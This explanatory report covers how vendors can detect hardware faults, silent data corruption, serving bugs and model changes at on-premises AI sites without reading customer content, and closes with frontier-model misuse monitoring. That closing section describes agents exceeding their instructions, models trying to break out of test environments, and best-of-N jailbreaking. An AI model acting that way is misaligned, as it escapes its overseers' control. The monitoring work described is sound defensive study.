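Long prompts also delay the first token. A vendor who sees the delay but no token counts can't tell whether a server is failing or a legal team has started uploading contracts. A range, such as 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, is usually precise enough to show which. Microsoft's engineers faced a similar trade-off and left the time between tokens out of their published figures, because readers could have used it to work out how many tokens the service generated.

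*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 serious incidents in a large Microsoft service between April and June 2025. The inference engine caused about 60% of them, mostly through timeouts and exhausted resources. Infrastructure caused about 20%, and bad servers accounted for roughly a fifth of those, or only about 4% of all the incidents. Slow saturation was visible in ordinary measurements. As the service generated more tokens, the 75th-percentile time to first token rose from 0.21 seconds in April to 0.27 seconds in May and June.

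Automatic monitoring caught about 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. Low traffic delayed some detections, which is a concern for small sites. If only two requests arrive overnight and both fail, an alert that requires a hundred errors will not trigger before staff arrive in the morning. The operator can send its own short test request every minute and check that an answer comes back.

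Test requests also help detect hangs, in which a program stops making progress without crashing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes failed network cards that left jobs hanging because a bug in the communication software kept the error from reaching the programs that used it. The operator needs a time limit on each step to detect such hangs, since no error code arrives.

### How often the hardware fails

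The best-known failure count comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs, a common unit for large models, would have roughly one interruption a month. Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, so the rack would have one hardware interruption every five or six weeks.

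IBM's experience is similar, though the figure is secondhand. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many failures needed repair by the vendor. If the percentage refers to servers, a rack of 18 would have a failure every one to three months.

Fault figures from training may not apply to serving, even though both use the same GPUs and network equipment (*LUMEN*, 2026). Thousands of GPUs work in step during training, so one failure can stop the entire job, whereas the same failure in serving stops one replica. Training also keeps GPUs busy for weeks, while an office's use of a model rises in the morning and falls at night. Serving's lighter average load does not guarantee fewer faults, because the daily heating and cooling can loosen electrical contacts.

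Error rates also differ between chip generations. H100 GPUs on Delta had memory errors 3.2 times as often per GPU as the older A100s, although other critical parts of the H100 were more reliable. *Leto* (2026) suggests that the H100's larger memory may explain some of the difference.

Saereesthitipak and colleagues at Nvidia followed a serving cluster of 918 recent GPUs, with about 150 replicas, for 18 weeks. They counted 5,762 restarts, or about one every three days per replica. At that rate, a 72-GPU rack with nine replicas would have two or three restarts a day. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes. Only three episodes clearly required the operator to reset GPUs.

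The serving software thus failed far more often than the chips. In 77% of the restarts, the replica returned on the same GPUs, with no sign of a serious hardware error on that server during the week. *Leto* cites a similar result from a 256-GPU training study, where restarting the processes fixed 73% of failures. The three resets may understate how often hardware failed, because the remaining 1,319 restarts were ambiguous and the count leaves out replicas that the system moved to another server. The cluster also ran many different models, and replicas at a site with one settled model might crash less often.

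Most of these engine failures produced no Xid code, so a vendor that monitored only the chips would have missed them. The cluster's monitoring system found them by reading a restart counter and a readiness flag every 15 seconds, neither of which contains any prompt text.

Each failure does more harm at a small site. The cluster described in *Beam Model Technical Report* moves failed inference work to healthy servers, but a site whose only copy of the model fills the rack has nowhere to move it. *Story of Two GPUs* projected that larger systems would need about 5% spare capacity to cover GPU failures. In a 72-GPU rack, that is roughly one four-GPU server, and keeping it spare helps only if the model can run on the other 68 GPUs.

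### Predicting failures from the records

Some GPU failures give enough warning for an operator to move work to another GPU first. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor built for ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The predictor reads temperature, power, link traffic, memory errors and other measurements once a minute. A hot GPU may just be busy, so the predictor compares each GPU with the others on the same server that are doing the same task. A separate statistical model for each type of fault estimates the risk of that fault over the next six hours. Operators get an alert only if several recent estimates are high, which filters out brief spikes.

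The researchers trained the system on earlier records and tested it on later ones. An alert counted as correct if the fault followed within 48 hours.

| Fault | Correct alerts | Faults caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 63% | 80% | 23 hours |
| Failed switch to spare memory | 61% | 42% | 22 hours |
| Unexplained power error | 22% | 70% | 36 hours |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 67% | 33% | 17 hours |

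These results are useful but patchy, and some rest on very few cases. The test contained only six faults of the last type, and the system caught two. ByteDance then tuned a version to detect failures in switching to spare memory with fewer false alarms, and ran it for a month on more than 10,000 GPUs. Engineers confirmed 40 of its 50 alerts. ByteDance keeps the total number of failures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many the system missed.

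A small site could not build such a predictor from its own records. At ByteDance's rate, a 72-GPU rack would produce about three confirmed alerts of this type a year, or about one in the rolling 100-day window that ByteDance uses to retrain its model. An isolated site also gets no warning when a new driver or a bad batch of chips starts failing elsewhere.

The site can still apply Nvidia's fixed thresholds and compare GPUs within each server. A vendor can also train a predictor on data from its own data centres and deliver it with a software update, so the customer's records never leave the site. But if the site sends nothing back, the vendor cannot learn whether the predictor works under that site's cooling and workload.

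Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service announced in December 2025 and now generally available, pools anonymous fault records from all participating sites. Nvidia plans to add failure prediction based on these records in later releases. Customers choose whether to install the software, which can read measurements but cannot change the machines. Its open-source agent, a small program that runs on each server, sends readings from the GPUs, links and network to Nvidia's cloud. Customers can inspect the code or write a sample of the output to a local file before they send anything. The service is initially for organisations that manage their own equipment, so in an AI Factory the decision to install it would probably fall to AWS.

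Pooling cannot help predict failures that give no warning, and for these a spare server is more useful than a better predictor. On Delta's A100s, link errors between GPUs occurred without an earlier hardware error, as did 99% of timeouts in the small processor that manages each GPU. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) also cautions against assuming that every failure has a numeric precursor.

### Silent data corruption

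Sometimes a chip computes a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes some cases to permanent or marginal defects in the chip, which may cause errors only occasionally. Error-correcting code does not help much, because it checks whether memory has preserved a number, not whether the chip calculated it correctly.

Silent data corruption caused six of Meta's 419 interruptions, or one every nine days across the whole cluster. At the same rate per GPU, a 72-GPU rack would have one such interruption every five or six years. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports secondhand that silent data corruption affected about one in 1,000 machines across Meta's fleet. If the same proportion held for AI servers, a site with 18 of them would have a roughly 2% chance of having a defective one. Both figures count only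 the corruption that Meta found, so the true rates are higher by an unknown amount.

The wrong numbers take several forms. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic circuits for more than three million simulator hours and found that single flipped bits were a minority of the resulting errors. Others turned a value into zero, infinity or "not a number", a special code for an invalid result. Software can easily check for infinities and invalid results, but that check misses wrong numbers that look ordinary.

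In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied real GPUs with such defects. When they ran a small language model on two types of defective GPU, the check for invalid numbers flagged all 220 requests on one type and all 240 on the other, so a badly corrupted model can be easy to catch. In other calculations, however, the same GPUs produced plausible wrong numbers. The researchers saved some of these, which were scores from a search of scientific papers, and gave them to models on healthy machines. In a few selected cases, the model reached the same verdict but cited different sentences as evidence. In a larger set of runs, not selected for altered search results, the answers varied no more than they did between repeated runs on correct data. Plausible errors can therefore change an answer, but this experiment gives no evidence that they often do.

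An operator can test for both kinds of error without any customer content. Yi and colleagues multiplied grids of whole numbers chosen so that the GPU could represent every product and running total exactly. They could therefore calculate the correct whole-number answer in advance. One faulty GPU returned 405,613.25 instead of 405,760. A site could run this test on a schedule and send the vendor only the GPU's label and "pass" or "fail".

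A short test can miss a defective GPU. Some of the defective GPUs Yi and colleagues examined failed more often on large calculations than on brief probes, so the test should use calculations close in size to those of the real model. The operator also has to repeat the test because a defect may be intermittent. Longer tests take the GPU away from users, which is inconvenient at a site with no spare.

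A site can also check for faults by repeating part of its real workload. A program on site reruns some requests on a second GPU, compares the results and reports only whether they match. Using the same GPU could miss a permanent defect, which may produce the same wrong answer twice. If the site rechecks 1% of requests, on average a hundred corrupted answers occur before the program catches one. Rechecking every request would catch the first corrupted answer but double the computing bill.

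Healthy machines can also give different results for the same input, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. In one biological search, two correct setups returned different top-ten lists for 174 queries until Yi and colleagues turned off a low-precision shortcut. To avoid investigating GPUs that work, a site that compares them has to run them with identical software and settings or allow for normal rounding differences.

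### Where service data stops helping

A vendor can find failed memory, overheating, power faults, broken links, crashed software or an overloaded server without seeing customer content. Each fault shows up in a metric or error code that the vendor can act on, then check again to confirm the repair.

A crash that depends on a particular prompt is harder to diagnose. The restart counter shows that the engine keeps failing, and an error code may show where, but the vendor may need a support bundle or a substitute document from the customer to find the bug.

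When a GPU fault produces wrong but plausible numbers, it goes unnoticed between tests because the GPU runs at a normal temperature, the queue is short and the answers arrive on time. Sound hardware running a model with the wrong settings would give the same readings.

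## How can a vendor tell that a model answers badly without reading its answers?

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude got worse answers than usual from servers that looked healthy. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software that serves the model. Anthropic ran most of the affected servers itself and could, under its own rules, read some of the conversations, but it still took a month to fix the earliest bug. A vendor whose model runs in a customer's building has to find the same kind of fault with less information.

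### Three bugs in Claude

On 5 August, some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers made the problem worse, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so some users had problems for a whole session while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

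On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It caused models to occasionally give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. This corruption bug affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected.

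The remaining bug was in a compiler. When a model writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software chooses at random among only the more likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these tokens faster. In late August it released new code for this step, which exposed the compiler bug. The bug sometimes made the approximation completely wrong, so the most likely token was left out. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a chip processes together), and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation.

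Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks throughout. These checks missed the drop in quality partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. The evaluations were also noisy, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the symptoms looked like random variation. Users complained, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect their complaints to its recent changes.

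Privacy controls slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. In an on-premises deployment, they could examine only the failures that the customer shared.

The bugs affected some platforms more than others. On Amazon Bedrock, which also serves Claude in AI Factories, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the corruption bug did not occur. Finding no faults in the developer's own cloud is therefore weak evidence about a customer's site, which has different chips and software around the model.

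Faults can also occur in the tools around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code then deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every subsequent turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test or its own daily use of the product. However, the bug was visible in service data, because each deletion also made the servers reprocess text that they would otherwise have kept in a cache. Anthropic thinks this is why users reported running through their usage limits faster. A vendor that tracked cache use by software version might have noticed the problem without reading any answers.

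### How many test questions it takes

A canary prompt is a test question that a program sends regularly to check whether the model still answers as expected. It might ask for the total of an invented invoice. Either the vendor or the customer can write the question. If the vendor writes it, the vendor can see the whole answer without learning anything about the customer.

Suppose a healthy model gets 90% of the canaries right and a fault lowers this to 85%. A batch of 100 cannot reliably show the difference, because luck alone commonly moves the score by three points in either direction. The usual formula for the number needed is

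$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the healthy accuracy and $p_1$ the faulty one. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 2.33 gives a false alarm in 1% of tests, and setting $z_\beta$ to 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real fault, which statisticians call 90% power. The sum is then (2.33 × 0.3 + 1.28 × 0.357) ÷ 0.05, or about 23, and its square is about 530.

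A fault that hits only some requests is much harder to find. Anthropic did not publish how far accuracy fell on the misrouted requests, so the table uses an assumed drop of 30 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, average accuracy falls by only 0.24 points.

| Fault | Fall in average accuracy | Canaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every request, 90% to 85% | 5 points | 530 |
| 30-point loss on 16% of requests | 4.8 points | 580 |
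| 30-point loss on 0.8% of requests | 0.24 points | 200,000 |
| 30-point loss on 0.18% of requests | 0.054 points | 4 million |
| 30-point loss on one server, tested directly | 30 points | 20 |

At one canary a minute, a test takes about nine hours with 530 canaries and more than four months with 200,000. The misrouting would have ended long before the longer test finished.

The last row suggests that it is better for a program to send canaries to each server separately. The healthy servers then no longer dilute the result, and 20 questions are enough to expose a server that has lost 30 points. A small site has few servers, so the total number of questions stays small. But a test that goes straight to a server cannot detect an error in routing, so some canaries have to take the same route as users' requests. Each of these should open a new session, because otherwise a program that started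 on a healthy server might stay there and report good results indefinitely.

At a 1% false alarm rate, a site that completes a test every nine hours would have about ten false alarms a year. The vendor can repeat any failed test before it calls an engineer, since two independent false alarms in a row should happen only once in 10,000 tries.

### Asking the same questions again

The vendor can learn more from each canary by comparing answers to the same question before and after a change. Most questions are so easy or so hard that their score stays the same, so they don't help show whether the model got worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the questions whose score flips. If the model is as good as before, a flip is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If clearly more answers flip from right to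 wrong, that is evidence of a fault.

Harmless rounding differences, which also complicate comparisons between chips, cause some flips in a healthy system. When Kübler and colleagues at Amazon reran a small Llama model on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of the scores flipped. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy.

The number of questions needed for a comparison of this kind is roughly the flip rate times $(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2$, divided by the square of the fall in accuracy. At flip rates of 1.3% to 2.8%, detecting the 0.24-point fall takes about 30,000 to 60,000 questions instead of 200,000. The reduction may be smaller for models that reason at length before answering, because harmless rounding differences affect their scores more.

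The method found real faults in Amazon's experiments. Storing a small model's intermediate results at lower precision reduced its score by 0.79 points, a drop that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tests. A compressed version of a larger model fell from 57% to 18%, which the researchers attributed to a probable bug in the serving software, since the same compressed model did much better in another engine. They also report detecting a 0.3-point drop at a 5% false alarm rate, but it would not have counted at the 1% rate used above.

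Kübler and colleagues also suggest a way to shorten the test, which would help a site without a spare server. They asked each of 12,032 questions ten times with some randomness switched on, and 5,604 gave the same result every time. Dropping these questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that later appeared in degraded models.

### Replaying real answers on site

Canaries test the model only on the vendor's questions, which differ from what users ask. A checking program on site could instead replay a sample of real conversations, as it would to catch a defective chip, but on a trusted copy of the model. It would send the vendor only a score for how well the copy's answers agree with the originals.

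A vendor cannot rely on checking for identical text, because a healthy model's text can vary too. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the batch size made two small Llama models choose a different token for 0.3% to 0.6% of tokens. At a rate of 0.5% per token, a healthy 500-token answer has a 92% chance of diverging somewhere, and everything after that point may differ too.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get round this by checking one token at a time. A common way to choose a token is to give each candidate a score, add random noise to the scores and take the highest. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. The checker does the following:

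1. It takes a finished conversation, together with the seed the server used.
2. It feeds the whole text to the trusted copy, which computes its own scores for the candidates at every position.
3. It adds the same noise and notes which token the trusted copy would have chosen.
4. If the server chose the same token, the difference is zero. If not, the difference is the gap between the two tokens' scores.
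5. It averages the differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above the range seen in healthy systems.

A healthy server and the trusted copy agreed on more than 98% of tokens, and most of their disagreements were near-ties. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, produced larger gaps, which the method detected almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took a few thousand tokens. The researchers also simulated a bug that chose 1% of tokens at random from the few most likely. They caught it easily in one model, but in a larger one, ordinary differences between chip types hid the mildest version of the bug until the researchers gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

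This method should work well for a bug like the one that dropped Claude's best token, since the trusted copy would keep choosing the token that the server had dropped. Reading a finished text is three to five times as fast as writing it, so checking 1% of requests would add perhaps a third of a percent to the computing work. However, the sample must include some of the bad responses. If 0.8% of requests are bad and the program checks 1%, only one request in 12,500 is both bad and checked. The program also needs to score each conversation separately, because a combined score would hide a few bad conversations among the healthy ones.

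The method requires the model's weights, so the customer could not run it on Claude without the developer's help. The trusted copy should also run on different serving software, because two copies of the same buggy program would produce the same errors. A faster variant from Karvonen and colleagues compares compressed records of the model's internal state and detects 4-bit rounding within two tokens. Those records derive from the customer's text, so only the final score should leave the site.

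### Checking whether it is still the same model

A vendor may want to test only whether anything about a model has changed. Researchers first developed such tests for customers who suspected that a cloud provider was serving a cheaper version of the model they had paid for. The vendor of an on-premises system can use them to find a bad update or a wrong configuration, and the developer can use them to check on the operator.

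For *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a provider, and the same from a trusted copy of the model. They counted how often two answers had the same token or character in the same position. If answers match more often within each collection than between the two, the collections probably came from different systems. At a 5% false alarm rate, this test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, they used it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some were further from the original than a different model would have been.

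However, a difference does not always mean lower quality. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the difference explained only about 40% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services. A difference gives the vendor reason to investigate, but the vendor still needs the scored canaries to determine whether users are worse off.

A test based on token probabilities takes much less computation. The monitor records the probability the model assigned to each of the most likely next tokens, instead of the token it chose. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Because the probabilities vary between identical requests, they averaged them over many requests. They then compared the old averages with the new ones. To check whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly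 mixed the old and new readings, split them at random, and counted how often the difference was as large as the real one.

This test detected a single step of additional training in small open models. Running it on a service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 commercial services and found 37 suspected changes. They set a high threshold to limit false alarms, but no provider they asked confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

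The one-letter "x" test exercises little of the system. It checks only the first token of the answer, so it would miss a fault that appears only in long answers, as well as a bug in handling long documents. It also cannot distinguish a new driver from a damaged model, but the vendor knows when it installed updates and can concentrate on changes that match no update. The vendor should record probabilities only for canaries. Chauvin and colleagues note that others have used a model's probabilities to recover the prompt, so the probabilities for a customer's own requests count as customer content.

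If the serving software does not report probabilities, the vendor can choose questions for which the model's top two tokens are almost equally likely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why the answers to these questions are so sensitive to changes in the model. With randomness turned almost off, a model with one clearly most likely token keeps giving that token after any small change, so a test cannot detect the change. If two tokens tie for first place, even a tiny change shifts the output towards one of them. To find such questions, the researchers sent many random ones three times each and kept those that got more than one answer. For most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The resulting test cost a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that also relied on text alone.

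The choice of prompt matters for other tests too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examined a service that secretly sends a tenth of its requests to a 4-bit copy of a small model. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, the paper's test identified 42% of the copy's replies, and about 72 requests were enough to detect the substitution. With a more predictable prompt, the test identified only 6% of the copy's replies, barely above its false alarm rate of 5%. For models that use tools, *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model picks each available tool, a behavior that a test of ordinary text might not cover.

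A dishonest operator could recognise the test questions and send only those to a good copy of the model. To prevent this, *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires, for a small fraction of requests, cryptographic evidence that the operator ran the right model, and reports a slowdown of less than 1%. In an AI Factory, where AWS and the developer are partners, an honest mistake is more likely than cheating, and ordinary canaries are enough to detect it.

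### What users and customers can report

User complaints led Anthropic to its bugs in both 2025 and 2026. A user can complain without sending any text by pressing a "thumbs down" button. The site then sends the vendor a record of the rating, the server, the software version and the rough length of the prompt. The vendor can use these fields to see whether bad ratings cluster on one machine or began with one update, the connection Anthropic struggled to make.

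By the same formula, if users normally mark 1% of answers as bad and a fault doubles that rate, the vendor needs about 1,700 answers to detect the increase. A busy office might produce that many in a day. Ratings also cover the documents and tasks that matter to the customer. But people also mark answers as bad when a model refuses a request or when they dislike a correct answer, and few will notice a plausible wrong number in a long table.

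For errors like that, the customer can write its own test. A law firm might have its lawyers record the notice period in each of 300 old contracts, then ask the model for the same information after every update. The contracts and answers stay in the building. The firm tells the vendor only how many questions the model newly gets wrong and how many it newly gets right. Suppose 12 answers are newly wrong and 2 are newly right. If the model were as good as before, luck would produce a split at least that bad only about once in 150 tries. A private test can therefore be much smaller than a general one if the fault affects the firm's kind of work.

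The vendor has to trust the firm's marking, and a mistake in the answer key looks like a mistake by the model. Comparing scores on the same questions before and after an update removes most of this problem, because mistakes in the key affect both scores.

### Faults that only the customer's documents trigger

Canaries are usually short, self-contained questions in English because these are easy to write and mark, but customers' work is often different. A fault may appear only after 200,000 tokens of text, in Turkish legal language, in a scanned table with merged cells, or when the model calls the customer's own database. It may also depend on time, like the bug that began after the system had been idle for an hour. The vendor can add canaries for cases it anticipates, but it can't know the customer's documents well enough to anticipate them all.

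In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved faults in two popular open-source serving engines. In every case the engine kept running without an error message. The causes were spread over the whole system, from the engine's logic to the low-level code for the chips. One bug cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months looking in the wrong place before they found it.

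When a customer notices a fault like this, it has the failing document and the vendor has the engineers. A support bundle of logs may not help, since nothing in the logs looks wrong. The customer can instead send an invented substitute, as it might for a document that crashes the server. Suppose a bank finds that the model gives the wrong interest rate when it summarises long loan agreements:

1. The bank records the conditions: software version, settings, language, length in tokens, tools in use, and where in the document the correct rate appears.
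2. It asks the same question repeatedly to see how often the fault occurs. A fault that appears in one run out of ten needs about 22 runs for a 90% chance of showing up at all.
3. It replaces names and figures with invented ones and checks that the model still fails.
4. It replaces the remaining text with standard clauses or public documents of similar length, one part at a time. If the fault disappears, the last part replaced probably matters, and the bank looks for an invented substitute that has the same layout or vocabulary.
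5. It cuts away everything that the fault doesn't need.
6. Someone who knows the original reads the result and then sends it to the vendor with the correct answer.

Shortening the example in step 5 helps privacy as well as diagnosis, because two pages are easier to check for leaks than 300. The bank could have the on-site model write the substitutes, but a model that has just read the original may copy details from it, so a person still has to check them.

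The vendor then has a test case it can run repeatedly. Developers had built such a minimal example in more than 60% of the cases that Gu and colleagues examined. Gu and colleagues' tool, *EKKA*, runs test prompts through both the faulty engine and a slower one known to be correct. It compares the intermediate calculations and looks for the earliest point where they differ by more than rounding would explain. On a set of real faults, it identified the right component on the first attempt 80% of the time, for about $30 per fault. None of these steps requires the customer's text.

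This procedure will fail for some faults. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, so even a perfect imitation of the failing document could work on the vendor's machine in a batch of a different size. The customer would also have to record the batch size, which engines do not necessarily log for each request. If a defective chip is computing plausible but wrong numbers, the bank's document may have nothing to do with the fault, and the vendor should test the hardware first.

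### Summaries of what people use the model for

A vendor could write better canaries if it knew roughly what the customer's staff do with the model. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built to learn this about its cloud users without having employees read their conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation and is instructed to leave out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and drops small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A model then summarises each remaining group, and another check grades the summaries for privacy from 1 to 5, with 1 for those that contain names or other direct identifiers.

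Each step can fail, and *Clio* acknowledges that the failures may be connected. If a model doesn't recognise an unusual identifier as personal when it writes the description, a similar model may not recognise it in the final check. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio's output, and *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests summaries of this kind for leaks. A minimum group size of 50 conversations doesn't protect a user if an attacker wrote the other 49, so a system should count users as well as conversations.

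Later systems aim for a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Urania* (2025) uses differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness so that including or removing any one conversation changes the chance of any output by at most a fixed factor. It builds its summaries only from keywords that several conversations share. *CALLIOPE* (2026) aims to produce private summaries without embeddings, the lists of numbers that *Urania* uses to find similar conversations.

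A guarantee for each conversation suits a cloud service with millions of unrelated users, but at an on-premises site the secret often belongs to the organisation. If 300 conversations at the law firm concern the same takeover, a summary that reads "due diligence on an offshore wind company" meets the minimum size and identifies no lawyer, but it reveals the deal. Differential privacy also weakens in this situation. If the fixed factor for one conversation is 1.1, the factor for 300 of them is 1.1 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is too large to give useful protection. At a smaller office, few topics reach the minimum of 50 conversations, so the system drops most of what the vendor wanted to learn.

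The full summaries are therefore safer on site, where the customer's staff can use them to choose test questions. The customer can give the vendor counts in categories fixed in advance, such as language, prompt length, file type and tool. If a table shows that a tenth of requests are in Turkish and longer than 100,000 tokens, the vendor can see which canaries it lacks without learning the name of any client or project.

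## What has to be monitored when a frontier model is deployed?

Users may report bad answers, but few report their own misuse, so the vendor or the customer has to look for it. How much content a monitor needs to process depends on what it is meant to detect.

### What developers look for

Leading developers publish frameworks listing the dangers they test for before releasing a model. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 assessed four: harmful autonomous action by models in high-stakes settings, automation of AI research, help with known chemical and biological weapons, and help with new ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that cyberattacks are not among the four but drove more of the changes in the report than anything else. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that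 improves itself. Google's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation of people's beliefs.

These frameworks deal with what a model could do. Once the model is in use, a monitor has to detect when someone uses it to do those things, or when the model does them without being asked.

| Threat | What the monitor looks for | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
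| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Requests for methods of making or spreading an agent | Prompts, responses and uploaded files |
| Help with cyberattacks | Attempts to find and exploit flaws in someone's systems | Prompts, responses, and code that the model writes or runs |
| Stolen credentials | An account that suddenly behaves differently | Login and usage records, then prompts |
| Coordinated accounts | One project split among several accounts | Account records, and prompts from all the accounts |
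| Agents that exceed their instructions | Actions outside the task | Instructions, tool inputs and outputs, and written reasoning |

Monitoring for biological weapons requires a close reading of the text because vaccine researchers and weapon makers use many of the same terms. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report released with them, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for help with new weapons. This judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

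Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. If Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. An on-premises site that relied on this safeguard would also need Opus 4.8 installed.

Anthropic argues in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that AI is more dangerous for speeding up every stage of a cyberattack for people with few resources than for writing programs that exploit a flaw. Some of those stages look like office work, such as writing a polite email to an accounts department or summarising 4,000 stolen documents. The report's cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so monitoring only the most powerful models would miss much of this misuse.

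When credentials are stolen, the customer is usually the victim and wants the monitoring to work. A login at an odd hour or a jump in token counts may be a sign of theft, but an employee working to a deadline can cause both. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems and staff, and caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. Anthropic gave no total, so outsiders cannot tell how many it missed.

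An attacker can divide a task among several accounts so that no single account asks for anything alarming. People also use coordinated accounts to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts, too many for anyone to detect the attack by reading conversations one at a time.

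An agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task by using tools, can cause harm even when nobody intends it. *Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things a monitor should detect. The monitor is now usually another language model. It reads customer content, because it reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes down as it works), or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

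The monitor also has to be fast enough to stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches the company's models during tests for attempts to break out of the test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors review conversations later, which requires someone to store them.

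### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring prompts and outputs to be stored, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, they are stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. This changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose data Anthropic already kept, but organisations with zero data retention had to give it up wherever they wanted to use the new models.

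Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Examples include espionage campaigns, data extortion campaigns and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic says that by default none of its employees can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. The system deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

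Amazon Bedrock enforced the rule in software. AWS's *Data retention* explains that, at launch, Bedrock blocked requests to either model unless the customer had chosen a setting called "provider_data_share". Anthropic's page says that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS, while AWS describes the setting as an instruction to share data with the model's provider. Both can be true if Anthropic's systems or reviewers examine the data inside AWS, but a customer would want to know which of Anthropic's people can do so.

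Some organisations refused to accept the retention rule, including the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on questions it keeps secret. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because they would have exposed the questions. In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It nonetheless called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic probably believes in the measure, since it was willing to risk losing business over it, but that doesn't show how many attacks the measure stops.

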